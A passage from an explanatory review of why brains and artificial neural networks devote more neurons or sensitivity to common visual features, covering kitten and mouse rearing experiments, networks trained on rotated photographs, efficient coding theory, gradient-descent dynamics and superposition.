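where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up an already clean feature brings little benefit. The best solution is s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for all the others. As N grows, the cutoff moves down the ranking in proportion to N^(1/β), so more features get a clean unit and the features already above the cutoff become cleaner still. The measured powers of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

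In this model, an important feature gets a cleaner unit rather than more units, so the model does not explain an excess like that of V1 neurons tuned to horizontal and vertical orientations. The model also assumes the ranking of features instead of deriving it from training. The DINOv3 networks did not follow the trend at all. Their training constrains activity in the middle layers, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are divided among units.

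### Simple and complex features in a ResNet

If many units mix features, a survey can look for features in combinations of units. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* for a ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They found 10,000 combinations of the 2,048 units in its last layer before the decision. Together, these combinations reproduced the layer's activity well enough to preserve over 99% of the network's predictions.

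They then measured how much computation each feature needs. For every layer ℓ, they fitted a linear readout that predicts the feature's final value z from the layer's activity, and defined complexity as

K = 1 − average over layers of Var(z) · R²_ℓ

R²_ℓ is the share of the feature's variation that the readout predicts from layer ℓ, and Var(z) is the feature's variance, which is usually close to 1. A feature that the readout can predict with an R² of 0.9 from every layer has a complexity of 0.1. In a ten-layer network, if the readout could predict the feature with an R² of 0.9 from the last layer but not at all from the others, the complexity would be 0.91.

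The simplest features included sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks, and the most complex included ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs. InceptionV1 detects curves early, within its first five layers, but that may be a different feature with the same name, since people named the features in both networks by looking at images.

Simple features tended to appear earlier in training. Fel and colleagues saved the network at each of 90 passes through the training images and checked how well a linear readout could already predict each final feature. The correlation between a feature's complexity and how late it became readable was close to 0.5, so complexity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in timing.

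Simple features are also spread over more units. When the researchers masked 10%, 50% or 90% of the units, the remaining activity preserved simple features better than complex ones. This is the study's closest approximation to counting neurons per feature, and it suggests that easily computed features are over-represented in number of units as well as in strength.

Fel and colleagues measured how much the network uses a feature by multiplying the feature's value by its weight in the decision and averaging the size of the result over many images. After one pass through the training images, this contribution had no clear relation to the feature's complexity. By the end of training, simple features contributed more than complex ones, partly because the important features became simpler. Among the 1% that contributed most, average complexity fell during training as the network learned to compute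 them in earlier layers.

The complex features still mattered. Most contributed little individually, but accuracy dropped noticeably when the researchers removed them in growing numbers.

The link between simplicity and contribution may also partly reflect how often features occur. A feature that is absent from most photographs has a small average contribution even if it is decisive when present. If its variance is well below 1, the formula also makes it look more complex than it is. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that frequent features score as more important, and suggest this could help explain why the most important features become simpler. The two explanations are hard to separate in ordinary photographs, because sky appears behind many kinds of objects and insect legs appear mainly on insects.

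## Experiments that change what the animal or network sees

Experimenters can test whether experience produces the excess of neurons for horizontal and vertical edges. They change what a young animal or an untrained network sees, then check whether the share of neurons for each orientation changes.

### Kittens that saw one orientation

In 1970 Blakemore and Cooper kept kittens for several hours a day inside a drum with vertical or horizontal lines painted on its wall. The kittens spent the rest of the day in a dark room with their mothers. After several months, electrode recordings showed more neurons selective for the orientation the kittens had seen. Another group later repeated the experiment and found no statistically significant effect, as Tanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2020) recount in *Development and Reorganization of Orientation Representation in the Cat Visual Cortex*.

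Other early stripe-rearing experiments conflict just as much. Some found no neurons for the unseen orientations, while others found no change in the distribution, according to the review in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* by Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013). The experiments differed in equipment, the animals' starting age and the length of exposure, and some probably sampled too few neurons.

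Optical imaging has since confirmed the effect, but estimates of its size vary. The same review reports that one imaging group found the experienced orientation gained roughly 60% in cortical area, while another found a three- to sixfold over-representation. The larger figure comes from kittens that wore goggles day and night, with cylindrical lenses that stretch everything in view along one direction. The goggles kept the orientation fixed on the retina, and the kittens needed no periods in the dark.

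Tanaka, Tani and colleagues (2009), in *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex*, used these goggles to find out when the cortex is most easily changed. Each kitten wore them for two weeks, and the team imaged its cortex within hours of taking them off.

| Age when goggles went on | Change in V1 |
|---|---|
| 16–17 days | Horizontal took over completely; vertical gained moderately |
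| 27–29 days | Vertical took over almost completely; horizontal was still predominant |
| 49–54 days | Little gain for either; vertical lost slightly |

When exposure began later, the experienced orientation instead ended up with less cortex than normal. After one adult cat wore vertical goggles for a month, 11% of its V1 preferred vertical, whereas an even split among the six test orientations would give each 17%. A simple rule that neurons go to whatever the animal sees most would not predict this.

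Early changes could also disappear quickly. Three days of normal vision erased the excess in four kittens that had started two weeks of goggle-wearing at 29 to 39 days of age, but only part of it in four that had started earlier. Four to six weeks of goggle-wearing left a moderate excess, which was still there after three more weeks of normal rearing in the two kittens that Tanaka and colleagues followed that long.

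The change depends on activity within the cortex. In three kittens, Tanaka and colleagues infused one hemisphere with a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which help strengthen connections between neurons that are active together. In the two younger kittens, nearly all of the untreated hemisphere came to prefer vertical, while the treated hemisphere showed only a weak bias. The drug also reduced orientation selectivity in general, so its effect was not limited to this kind of learning.

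### Changed preferences or silent neurons

The experienced orientation could gain a larger share of the responsive neurons without any neuron changing its preference, if neurons tuned to unseen orientations stopped responding. Two-photon imaging can distinguish this from a change in preference because it also shows the silent cells that electrodes miss, according to the talk abstract *How sensory deprivation and learning change neuronal responses in mouse visual cortex*.

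*Sensitivity Profile for Orientation Selectivity in the Visual Cortex of Goggle-Reared Mice* used this method on mice after one week of vertical-only vision. Compared with normal mice, the goggle-reared mice had a higher density of neurons preferring vertical and somewhat fewer preferring horizontal. The totals hardly differed, with 452 orientation-selective neurons in the goggle-reared mice and 474 in the normal mice, and 44% of all neurons responding to gratings compared with 41%. If the goggles had only silenced neurons, the totals would have fallen and the number of vertical neurons would have stayed the same, so the results fit better with neurons changing their preference.

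The evidence is fairly thin. Each group had only three mice, the loss of horizontal neurons was not statistically significant, and the estimate of 41% had a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the experimenters could have missed moderate silencing. They also compared different mice instead of following the same neurons through the exposure.

Kreile, Bonhoeffer and Hübener (2011), in *Altered Visual Experience Induces Instructive Changes of Orientation Preference*, also found more neurons preferring the experienced orientation, fewer preferring the others and no significant change in the proportion that responded. But the shift appeared only in the lower part of the cortical layer they imaged, while in the one-week experiment it appeared in the upper part. The reason for the difference is unclear.

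Mice also differ from cats in how long the effect lasts. Optical imaging of a larger number of mice showed the strongest shifts between four and seven weeks of age and no significant shift at ten weeks. At 12 and 15 weeks, the representation of the experienced orientation grew again, whereas in adult cats it shrinks.

### Preferences that experience does not remove

Some orientation preferences exist before an animal has had much visual experience. In normal kittens, horizontal orientations are overrepresented in the cortex until about five weeks of age, after which vertical orientations are slightly overrepresented. The early horizontal bias may explain why horizontal goggles had a stronger effect than vertical ones in the youngest kittens. The normal mice had a horizontal bias at every age from three to 15 weeks.

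Rearing with diagonal lines gives more direct evidence. Hunt and colleagues describe an experiment by Leventhal and Hirsch in which each eye of a cat saw a different diagonal. Neurons still most often preferred horizontal and vertical lines, although neither eye had seen them. Henderson and Serences (2021) write in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience* that rearing cats in complete darkness can even increase the excess of neurons tuned to these orientations.

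Henderson and Serences also cite work suggesting that mice and ferrets start with a strong cardinal bias, which normal vision then weakens. The steady horizontal bias in the goggle experiments does not fit this well, at least for mice. In monkeys, the cardinal excess in V2 grows with age.

An innate bias could still reflect the statistics of natural scenes, if evolution has adapted the visual system to them. It could also have a cause unrelated to scenes, such as the organisation of the balance and eye-movement systems around the horizontal axis. Rearing experiments cannot separate these explanations, because both predict a bias that exists before the animal sees anything.

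### A model of altered rearing

Hunt and colleagues tested whether a single learning principle, sparse coding, could explain what happens in animals raised with abnormal vision. In sparse coding, a system learns to represent each image with a few strongly active units out of a large set. They applied three sparse-coding algorithms to 100,000 pairs of small patches from stereo photographs, one patch for each eye. To imitate abnormal rearing, they altered the patches before training.

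| Rearing condition | Change to the patches | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Blurred all orientations except one | More units for that orientation, with sharper tuning |
| Different stripes for each eye | Kept horizontal in one eye and vertical in the other | Each eye's units favoured the orientation it had seen |
| One eye covered | Blurred one eye's patches heavily | No orientation-selective units for the covered eye |
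| Eyes covered in turn | Blurred either eye at random | 89% of units responded almost entirely to one eye, against 17% normally |
| One eye covered part of the time | Mixed in 10% normal pairs | Substantial recovery of the covered eye |
| Squint | Paired patches from different places | Very few units responded equally to both eyes |

All six results resemble what experimenters have found in cats. The three algorithms gave largely similar results, although one showed a weaker recovery for the partly covered eye. This similarity makes it less likely that the results depend on the details of one algorithm.

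The model still needed some normal input, so Hunt and colleagues left 10% of the patches unaltered in both stripe conditions. Without these patches, most units lost their orientation selectivity. They suggest that the patches could stand in for structure that the cortex has before the eyes open. After horizontal stripe rearing, the model kept an excess of vertical units. The photographs contain many vertical edges, but the square pixel grid, which the eye's receptors do not share, may have exaggerated the excess.

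The model describes only the outcome of learning. It does not include a critical period, so it cannot explain why the same goggles have opposite effects on kittens and adult cats.

### Networks trained on rotated photographs

An experimenter can control every image a network receives, starting from when its weights are random. Several networks trained on ordinary photographs distinguish orientations best near horizontal and vertical. *Orientation representations in convolutional neural networks are more discriminable* (Henderson and Serences, 2019) reports this in NASNet and Inception-V3, and *Shared visual illusions between humans and artificial neural networks* (Benjamin, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) reports it in AlexNet. But the pixel grid is also horizontal and vertical, so these results do not show whether the photographs or the grid produced the bias.

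Henderson and Serences (2021) separated the effect of the photographs from that of the grid by rotating only the photographs. They trained four copies of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, to classify upright ImageNet photographs, four to classify photographs rotated by 22.5 degrees, and four to classify photographs rotated by 45 degrees. A round mask hid the photographs' straight borders. They left out the usual random mirror-flipping because it would have mixed leftward and rightward tilts.

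To test the networks, they filtered other photographs so that each contained a narrow range of orientations. They used the responses to estimate each layer's Fisher information about orientation, and summarised the bias as

B = (J_peak − J_base) / (J_peak + J_base)

J_peak is the information within 10 degrees of the orientations that should benefit, and J_base is the information within 10 degrees of two comparison orientations. B is zero if J_peak and J_base are equal, and one third if J_peak is twice J_base.

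Networks trained on upright photographs had the most information near horizontal and vertical, while networks trained on rotated photographs had the most near the rotated axes. The bias was about equally strong in both cases. In a late layer, units tuned to the most common training orientations were the most numerous and tended to have the narrowest tuning curves. Training therefore produced two of the differences that neuroscientists have measured in cortex.

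The information peaked about 5 degrees to either side of the most common orientations and dipped at those orientations, because so many narrowly tuned units had the flat tops of their tuning curves there. People's accuracy usually has a single peak at each cardinal orientation. The difference may be real, but experiments on people use fewer and more widely spaced orientations, which could hide a narrow dip.

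The bias appeared well before classification accuracy levelled off, and B was generally highest after 100,000 of the 400,000 training steps. This timing suggests that the bias is more than a by-product of a fully trained network, but it does not show that the bias helped the network to classify photographs. Learning about the same edges could have produced both the bias and the ability to classify.

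It is also uncertain where in the network the bias begins. Tests with filtered photographs showed little bias in the first few layers, but tests with finely striped gratings showed that many units in the first layer already preferred horizontal or vertical orientations.

### The pixel grid and overlapping pooling

*Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found the cardinal bias in a wider range of network designs. It measured how much each layer's activity changed when a small striped pattern turned slightly. VGG16, ResNet18 and vision transformers were all most sensitive when the stripes were near horizontal or vertical, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. The same designs with random weights did not show the bias, and shuffling a trained network's weights removed it.

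Training networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees only partly shifted their orientation bias. The networks became more sensitive to oblique orientations and less sensitive near horizontal and vertical, but they lost less sensitivity near horizontal and vertical than they would have if the bias had rotated the full 45 degrees.

Benjamin and colleagues traced this remainder to pooling, the step in which a network combines the responses in a small neighbourhood into one value. In some networks, such as AlexNet, the neighbourhoods overlap. AlexNet's are three positions wide but spaced two positions apart, so every second row and column belongs to two neighbourhoods. These shared rows and columns form a grid. A horizontal edge can lie entirely on or off a grid line, and a slight tilt changes which parts of the edge fall on the line, whereas an oblique edge crosses many grid lines both before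 and after a slight tilt. This is probably why overlapping pooling makes a network more sensitive to changes in orientation near horizontal and vertical, whatever photographs it learns from.

VGG-16's pooling neighbourhoods do not overlap, which may help explain why its bias rotated so fully in Henderson and Serences's experiments. Even so, their untrained networks had a weak cardinal bias in Fisher information, which in the deepest layer was about a fifth as strong as in the networks trained on upright images. The untrained networks had no excess of units tuned to cardinal orientations, so the two biases probably arise in different ways.

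Colour gives a cleaner test, because a square grid does not favour any hue. Benjamin and colleagues found that ResNet18 was more sensitive to changes among the hues that occur most often in ImageNet. They then trained it on photographs after shifting every pixel's hue by 90 degrees around the colour circle, which turns red into yellow-green, for example. The peaks in sensitivity shifted to match. This also shows that the peaks did not come from the scale used to measure hue, on which equal steps do not look equally large. Both experiments used the same scale, so peaks caused by it would have stayed where they were.

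### Motion preferences learned from still edges

A network trained on every value of a feature equally often may still not represent those values equally. In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) built a small network called MotionNet to judge the speed and direction of moving images. They made short films by sliding patches of photographs in eight directions, with the same number of films for each. They compare MotionNet's 128 filters with V1 neurons and its readout with MT.

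After training, more filters preferred horizontal or vertical motion than oblique motion, as in mouse V1. Rideaux and Welchman suspected that the edges in the photographs caused this. A vertical edge reveals movement to the left or right, but it looks the same when it slides along its own length. A network that learns from many vertical and horizontal edges would therefore develop many filters for motion across them.

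They tested this by training ten networks on each of several kinds of film:

- Photographs rotated by 45 degrees gave an excess of filters for oblique motion.
- Round dots, which have no overall orientation, gave an even spread of preferences.
- Dots stretched horizontally or vertically brought back the cardinal excess.
- Dots stretched along the diagonals gave an oblique excess.

The directions of motion were equally common throughout, so only the shapes in the films could have caused these differences. The even spread for round dots also shows that the square pixel grid was not enough to produce a cardinal excess in this network. Rideaux and Welchman had removed one clue that the grid might have given. A patch that moves right by exactly one pixel per frame stays sharp, while one that moves diagonally at the same speed has to be redrawn between pixels, so they chose speeds at which every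 film needed redrawing.

The imbalance also affected the readout, whose units were more sharply tuned to cardinal directions. Like people, MotionNet detected small changes in direction better near the cardinals. The cortical excess for cardinal motion could have the same origin, although the network result shows only that edges are sufficient to produce such an excess.

### Faces in uneven training sets

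Experience can also change how well a network distinguishes more complex objects. Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, studied VGG-Face, which identifies people from photographs. About 87% of the people in its training set were white, nearly 10% were black and about 2% were Asian. They froze the network and trained a new final layer to recognise 300 other people, 100 from each group. The network identified white faces more accurately than Asian ones. It also identified white faces more accurately than black ones, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

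To test whether the training set was responsible, they retrained the network on white faces only, on Asian faces only, or on equal numbers of both. They tested each version on 100 new people from each group. The version trained on white faces was better at white faces, the version trained on Asian faces was better at Asian faces, and the version trained on both showed no significant difference. The reversal is good evidence that the mix of training faces caused the original gap between these two groups.

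Tian and colleagues also examined how the original network represented faces. White faces were further apart from one another than Asian or black faces were, and faces further from the average were easier to identify (a correlation of 0.58). These distances measure how much activity changes from one face to another, so they do not show that white faces had more units.

But frequency does not fully explain the spacing. The original training set had about four times as many black people as Asian people, yet black faces were closer together than Asian ones. Tian and colleagues did not report the spacing in the retrained networks, so their experiment shows that training changes accuracy but does not show whether it does so by moving faces apart.

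### Inherited biases and design choices

In both animals and networks, altered experience can change how many neurons each orientation gets. The sizes of the changes are not comparable, however, because stripe rearing removes most orientations from view, while rotating photographs changes which orientations are common and leaves the number and variety of edges almost unchanged. A network trained only on stretched images would be a closer match to the goggle-reared kittens. The networks trained on rotated photographs would be better compared with an animal that saw an otherwise normal world at a tilt.

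Animals and networks also start from different biases. A kitten's early preference for horizontal develops before it has seen much and may be an adaptation to natural scenes. A network's leftover preference for cardinal orientations comes from how engineers arrange pixels and pooling. A network could therefore match an animal's cardinal bias partly for a reason that doesn't apply to the animal. Measuring the network before training and again after training on rotated images would show how much of the match depends on the photographs.

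The animal and network experiments are least comparable on the effect of timing. In cats, the same exposure can greatly expand an orientation's share of cortex at four weeks of age but reduce it in adulthood. The network experimenters used the same set of images throughout training, so they could not have found a critical period. Switching from upright to rotated photographs at different stages of training would test whether networks have one.

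## Theories of why common features get more neurons

Rearing and retraining experiments show that the mix of images can change how a visual system divides its neurons, but not why common orientations get the larger share. One explanation, efficient coding, is that an uneven division makes the best use of limited neurons and spikes. Another is that a system that learns gradually learns common features first, so those features are still better represented when training stops. A newer explanation comes from artificial networks that have more features to represent than units. Such a network cannot represent every feature well, and training tends to preserve the features whose loss would increase its error most.

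### Efficient coding

In the 1950s and 1960s, Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow proposed that early sensory systems convey as much information about the environment as their resources allow. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, turned this idea into formulas. They consider N neurons that together fire R spikes per second on average and respond to one feature with value s, such as orientation. The function p(s) describes how common each value is in the environment. The argument runs as follows:

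1. Start with identical tuning curves at equal spacing, each overlapping its neighbours by the same amount. The Fisher information J is then about the same for every value of s.
2. Warp the axis. Let d(s) be the number of neurons per unit of s. Where d(s) is high, the peaks sit closer together and the curves become narrower in proportion, so neighbours overlap as before. A second function, the gain g(s), sets the height of the curves.
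3. Work out the effect on J. Doubling d makes every slope twice as steep, which quadruples J, while the number of neurons that respond to any one value stays the same. Doubling the gain doubles J, because the neurons' noise is Poisson. So J(s) is proportional to d(s)² g(s).
4. Choose d and g to maximise ∫ p(s) log[d(s)² g(s)] ds, subject to ∫ d(s) ds = N and ∫ p(s) g(s) ds = R. Apart from constants, this integral is a lower bound on the information that the responses carry about s, and the bound is close when noise is low.

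The solution is

d(s) = N p(s) and g(s) = R

Tuning width is then proportional to 1/p(s), Fisher information to p(s)², and the smallest detectable difference to 1/p(s).

The density is proportional to p(s) because adding neurons has diminishing returns. Adding a little density at s raises the integral by 2p(s)/d(s) per neuron. If this gain were larger at vertical than at 45 degrees, moving a neuron from 45 degrees to vertical would improve the code. No such move helps once p(s)/d(s) is the same everywhere, which means each neuron covers an equal share of what the animal sees.

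To make the problem solvable, Ganguli and Simoncelli assume that neurons packed more densely also have narrower tuning. Their result therefore doesn't show that doing both is better than doing only one. It also concerns values of a single feature, so it cannot predict how many neurons colour should get compared with shape.

### Different objectives, different exponents

The formulas change if the population optimises something other than information. One alternative is to minimise the average squared threshold, where the threshold is the smallest difference an observer can detect. Density is then proportional to the square root of p(s). The table compares a common value of s with one that is half as common.

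| At the common value | Maximising information | Minimising thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Density of neurons | 2 times as high | 1.4 times as high |
| Tuning width | 0.5 times as wide | 0.7 times as wide |
| Peak firing rate | The same | 0.7 times as high |
| Fisher information | 4 times as high | 1.4 times as high |
| Threshold | 0.5 times as large | 0.84 times as large |

Both goals belong to a family of goals with one adjustable number, α, in which neuron density is proportional to p(s) raised to the power (α − 1)/(3α − 1). Maximising information corresponds to α = 0 and minimising thresholds to α = −1. Because the power can be anything above one third, almost any excess of neurons would fit some member of the family, so neuron counts alone are a weak test. A better test is whether counts, tuning widths and thresholds all fit the same α.

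Ganguli and Simoncelli (2010), in *Implicit encoding of prior probabilities in optimal neural populations*, ran this kind of test on existing data. For orientation, they used three collections of photographs, 79 neurons from macaque V1 and the thresholds of four people. For spatial frequency, which is how fine a grating's stripes are, they had 317 V1 neurons. They used each goal's exponents to convert the neural and human measurements into a predicted p(s), then compared it with the photographs. The predictions based on maximising information matched the photographs well for both features. Those based on minimising thresholds matched poorly, partly because that goal requires raising the human thresholds to the fourth power, which greatly exaggerates how common cardinal orientations are.

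The thresholds are more informative here than the orientation counts. Wei and Stocker's *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood* approximates the distribution of orientations in natural images with a curve that is twice as high at the cardinals as at the obliques. Given that curve, about 60% of neurons would prefer orientations within 22.5 degrees of horizontal or vertical if the goal were to maximise information, and about 55% if it were to minimise thresholds. With a sample of 79 neurons, the standard error of these percentages is nearly 6 points, so the sample is too small to distinguish between the two goals.

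The optical imaging of macaques by Fang, Cai and Lu is also inconclusive. If "cardinal" again means within 22.5 degrees of horizontal or vertical, the 11% excess they found in V1 means that cardinal orientations take up 55.5% of that area, close to the prediction for minimising thresholds. The 25% excess they found in V4 means a share of 62.5%, slightly more than maximising information predicts. Different areas might be optimised for different goals, but choosing a separate exponent to fit each area would explain very little.

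The theory has also been applied to speed. In *Representation of environmental statistics by neural populations*, Ganguli and Simoncelli inferred how common each speed should be, once from neurons in macaque MT and once from two people's thresholds. The two estimates agreed closely. But they weren't compared with measurements of the speeds that animals or people see, so both could differ from the environment in the same way.

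An efficient population may also simplify the readout. To make the best guess about a faint stimulus, an observer should take into account how common each value is. If the readout uses only the neurons' preferred values as candidates, more of the candidates already lie near common values, so it needs no separate record of p(s). In simulations by Ganguli and Simoncelli with only ten neurons, the error of such a readout was within 1% of the ideal when the neurons fired rarely, but 25% above the ideal when they fired up to ten spikes each. This shortcut works only if neuron density is proportional to p(s), so it requires the population that maximises information.

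### Tests on human perception

If the brain has adapted to common orientations, the effect should show up in people's errors. In one experiment, five people compared the average tilt of two groups of small gratings. The gratings in a clear group all had the same orientation, while those in a noisy group varied with a standard deviation of about 22 degrees. People compared clear groups most accurately near horizontal and vertical. A noisy group looked up to 12 degrees closer to horizontal or vertical, whichever was nearer, than a clear group with the same average tilt.

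The experimenters then calculated which expectations about orientation would best explain these judgements. The expectations peaked at horizontal and vertical, and closely matched the distribution of edges in photographs of natural scenes. In a simulated population resembling V1, narrower tuning near those orientations produced most of the advantage in accuracy, while the extra neurons produced much of the bias.

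*The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* tests efficient coding with behaviour and brain imaging together. Ten people lay in a scanner and turned a line to match the orientation of a grating they had just seen, 1,200 times each. To estimate Fisher information from their answers, the researchers used

J(θ) ≥ [1 + b′(θ)]² / σ²(θ)

and treated the two sides as equal. Here b(θ) is the average error at orientation θ, b′(θ) is its slope and σ(θ) is the spread of the answers. The slope matters because the answers were actually more spread out near the cardinals. But the average answer also changed faster there than the grating did. If turning the grating by 1 degree moves the average answer by 2 degrees, a spread of 6 degrees in the answers represents only 3 degrees of uncertainty about the grating.

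After this correction, precision was highest at the cardinals. In an efficient code that maximises information, the square root of J should be proportional to p(θ), and the researchers found that the two had a similar shape. In the brain responses, the similarity was strongest in areas beyond V1.

They also surrounded the grating with a second one, tilted 35 degrees from vertical. This produces the tilt illusion, in which the central grating appears to lean away from the surround. Precision rose for central gratings close to the surround's orientation and changed little for the rest. Neighbouring parts of natural scenes often have similar orientations, so an efficient code should shift its precision toward the surround's orientation. The brain cannot grow new neurons each time the surround changes, so the shift in precision must come from how existing neurons respond.

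A model observer with the measured neural precision reproduced the illusion only when the researchers also assumed that people treat the surround's orientation as a boundary between categories. The illusion therefore supports efficient coding combined with this account of decisions, and does not test efficient coding alone.

### Why percepts can shift away from cardinal orientations

When people in the scanner saw a grating without a tilted surround, their answers shifted away from horizontal and vertical. This is puzzling because an observer who expects these orientations should lean towards them when unsure, as people seemed to do with the noisy groups.

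Wei and Stocker show that efficient coding can shift perceived orientations away from common ones. Suppose a grating is 10 degrees clockwise from vertical. Neurons are packed more densely on the side nearer vertical, so the same amount of noise in their responses might produce an error of 4 degrees towards vertical or 6 degrees away from it. If both errors are equally likely, the best guess is the average, 1 degree too far from vertical. This already accounts for vertical being common, because an efficient population spaces its neurons so that a stimulus is equally likely to fall in any gap between them.

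For small amounts of neural noise, the bias is approximately

b(θ) ≈ C × d/dθ [1/p(θ)²]

where C is a positive constant that grows with the noise. Moving away from a cardinal makes p smaller and 1/p² larger, so the bias points away from the cardinal.

Noise in the image instead widens the range of possible orientations equally on both sides. This adds no further shift away from vertical, but it gives expectations more influence. A noisy group should therefore look closer to vertical than a clear one, even if both look shifted away from it. This reconciles the two experiments. Wei and Stocker (2015), in *A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts*, developed the argument into a model fully specified by the distribution of natural stimuli.

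The earlier model also predicts that most tuning curves are lopsided, because it warps the axis. On a standard index of lopsidedness, the model neurons averaged 1.24 and recorded neurons in cat V1 averaged 1.26. This is better evidence for the model than the match in average tuning width, because Wei and Stocker set that width to agree with macaque recordings.

Brugger and Teufel (2024) explain the shift differently in *Sparse predictive-coding networks account for Bayesian and 'anti-Bayesian' effects*. They trained 40 small networks to reconstruct photographs using units that compete with their neighbours. The networks developed an excess of units tuned to cardinal (horizontal and vertical) orientations. Their representation of a grating was biased towards these orientations, and the bias was stronger when the contrast was high.

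An experimenter can only measure how a test grating looks compared with a reference. If the reference is clearer than the test, the reference's representation shifts further towards the cardinal, so the test seems to have shifted away from the cardinal. On this account, the brain's representations don't shift away from the cardinals. Brugger and Teufel point out that EEG recordings by Harrison, Bays and Rideaux also showed neural representations biased towards the cardinals.

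Both accounts explain why people see low-contrast gratings as shifted away from horizontal and vertical. But the clear and noisy groups differed in the spread of their orientations, which Brugger and Teufel did not vary. Their explanation would need to predict that this kind of noise has the opposite effect to low contrast, as Wei and Stocker's model does.

### Gradient descent

According to efficient coding, common features get more neurons because coding resources are scarce. This is less convincing as a general explanation because many artificial networks have more units in their inner layers than the image has pixels, and have no noise when researchers test them. Benjamin and colleagues argue that the imbalance can arise without scarcity from gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly changes a network's weights in the direction that most reduces its error.

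The simplest case is a network with one layer of weights that has to reproduce its input. Consider one principal component of the images, with variance v. Let w be the strength with which the network reproduces it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The network misses a fraction 1 − w of the component, so the average squared error is v(1 − w)². The slope of this error is proportional to v(1 − w), so in suitable units of time

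dw/dt = v(1 − w)

If w starts at 0, the solution is

w(t) = 1 − exp(−vt)

At t = 3, a component with variance 1 has reached a strength of 0.95, while one with variance 0.1 has reached 0.26. Sensitivity is the square of strength, so the network is about 13 times as sensitive to the stronger component. At t = 30, the weaker component also reaches 0.95. The network can learn both perfectly, so the gap depends entirely on when training stops.

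Benjamin and colleagues give a growth rate for a linear network with any number of layers L:

dσ/dt = L λ σ^(2(L−1)/L) (1 − σ)

Here σ is the component's strength and λ measures how much it varies in the inputs. With one layer, this is the equation above with λ = v. Their paper calls λ the standard deviation but defines it through the covariance matrix of the inputs, which makes it the variance. If the rate were the standard deviation, the weaker component would already have reached 0.61 at t = 3.

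Adding layers widens the gap. With two layers and a starting strength of 0.01, the stronger component reaches about 0.80 at t = 3 and the weaker one only about 0.02. A multilayer network learns a component slowly while its strength is small, so a component that grows slightly faster at first soon becomes much stronger than the other.

If a feature is either present or absent and appears in a fraction f of images, its variance is f(1 − f). For rare features this is close to f, so a feature that is twice as common has about twice the variance. But a feature that appears in 90% of images has the same variance as one that appears in 10%.

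When a one-layer network has to predict labels, the equation becomes dw/dt = c − vw, where c is the covariance between the component and the correct output. If two components correlate equally well with the output, the one with more variance has the larger c and grows faster at first. But the strengths settle at c/v, which is larger for the component with less variance, so in this simple case long training would eventually reverse the difference in strength.

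Common features are also often more useful for a task, so Benjamin and colleagues separated frequency from usefulness in an experiment. They trained a three-layer nonlinear network to sort gratings into 60 bins by orientation. The most common orientation appeared three times as often as the rarest, but they erased more of the labels on common orientations so that the whole training set contained the same amount of information about each orientation. The network still became more sensitive to the common ones. They showed this in only one network, but differences in the total information about each label can't explain the result.

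This explains differences in sensitivity, but not necessarily differences in the number of units. A network can strengthen a component by giving it more units or by giving the same units larger weights, and the two are equivalent in the equations. So the theory doesn't fully explain why Henderson and Serences found extra units in networks trained on photographs.

### Local learning rules

Gradient descent uses the error at the output to adjust every weight in a network. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain can do this and study local rules, which change a connection using only activity near it. Some local rules also produce more neurons for horizontal and vertical edges than for oblique ones. When Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill trained sparse-coding models on altered images, the models gave more units to whichever orientation was most common in those images.

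In *Emergence of probabilistic representation in the neural network of primary visual cortex*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) simulated a circuit with four excitatory neurons for every inhibitory one. A connection grew stronger when the input neuron fired just before the receiving neuron, and weaker when it fired just after. At first, most excitatory neurons preferred orientations near horizontal, as in young mice. After the circuit received orientations in the proportions found in natural images, its neurons' preferences clustered around both horizontal and vertical. Tuning did not become sharper overall, so the new clustering came from neurons changing their preferred orientations.

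Feedback inhibition was essential in the model. The inhibitory neurons initially responded most to horizontal orientations, which many excitatory neurons already preferred, so vertical orientations triggered less inhibition. Some neurons then shifted their preference towards vertical. The inhibition evened out as the preferences did.

The same team recorded from about 90 to 110 excitatory neurons in mouse V1 at each of three ages. Preferences clustered around horizontal at 17 to 18 days, and around both horizontal and vertical from 27 days onwards. This fits the model, but the goggle experiments described earlier found a horizontal bias in normal mice up to 15 weeks of age. The two groups used different methods and sampled different neurons, so it is unclear how much of the early bias disappears.

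These models are compatible with efficient coding, because a learning rule could be how neurons reach the arrangement that efficient coding describes as best. But a local rule could also produce a far from optimal excess of neurons that prefer horizontal and vertical edges, so finding such a rule in the brain would not show that the excess is efficient.

### Competition for limited capacity

A network can represent a feature as a direction in the space of its units' activities, using a combination of units instead of a single one. A layer with eight units can fit at most eight directions at right angles to one another. It can represent more than eight features if their directions overlap, but those features then interfere somewhat when they occur together. This arrangement, called superposition, works best when each feature is usually absent, because interference is then rare.

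Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small artificial networks in 2022. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, rebuilt their model and squeezed 32 features into eight dimensions. The network calculates

h = Wx, then x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The list x holds the values of the 32 features, h holds the eight activities, and x̂ is the network's reconstruction of the features. W and b are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was absent from 95% of the inputs. Training minimised the squared errors, each multiplied by the feature's importance, which fell by 10% from one feature to the next.

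The network represented the 22 most important features well and dropped the other 10 almost completely. No rule in the model set this cutoff, which fell where importance was about a tenth of the top feature's.

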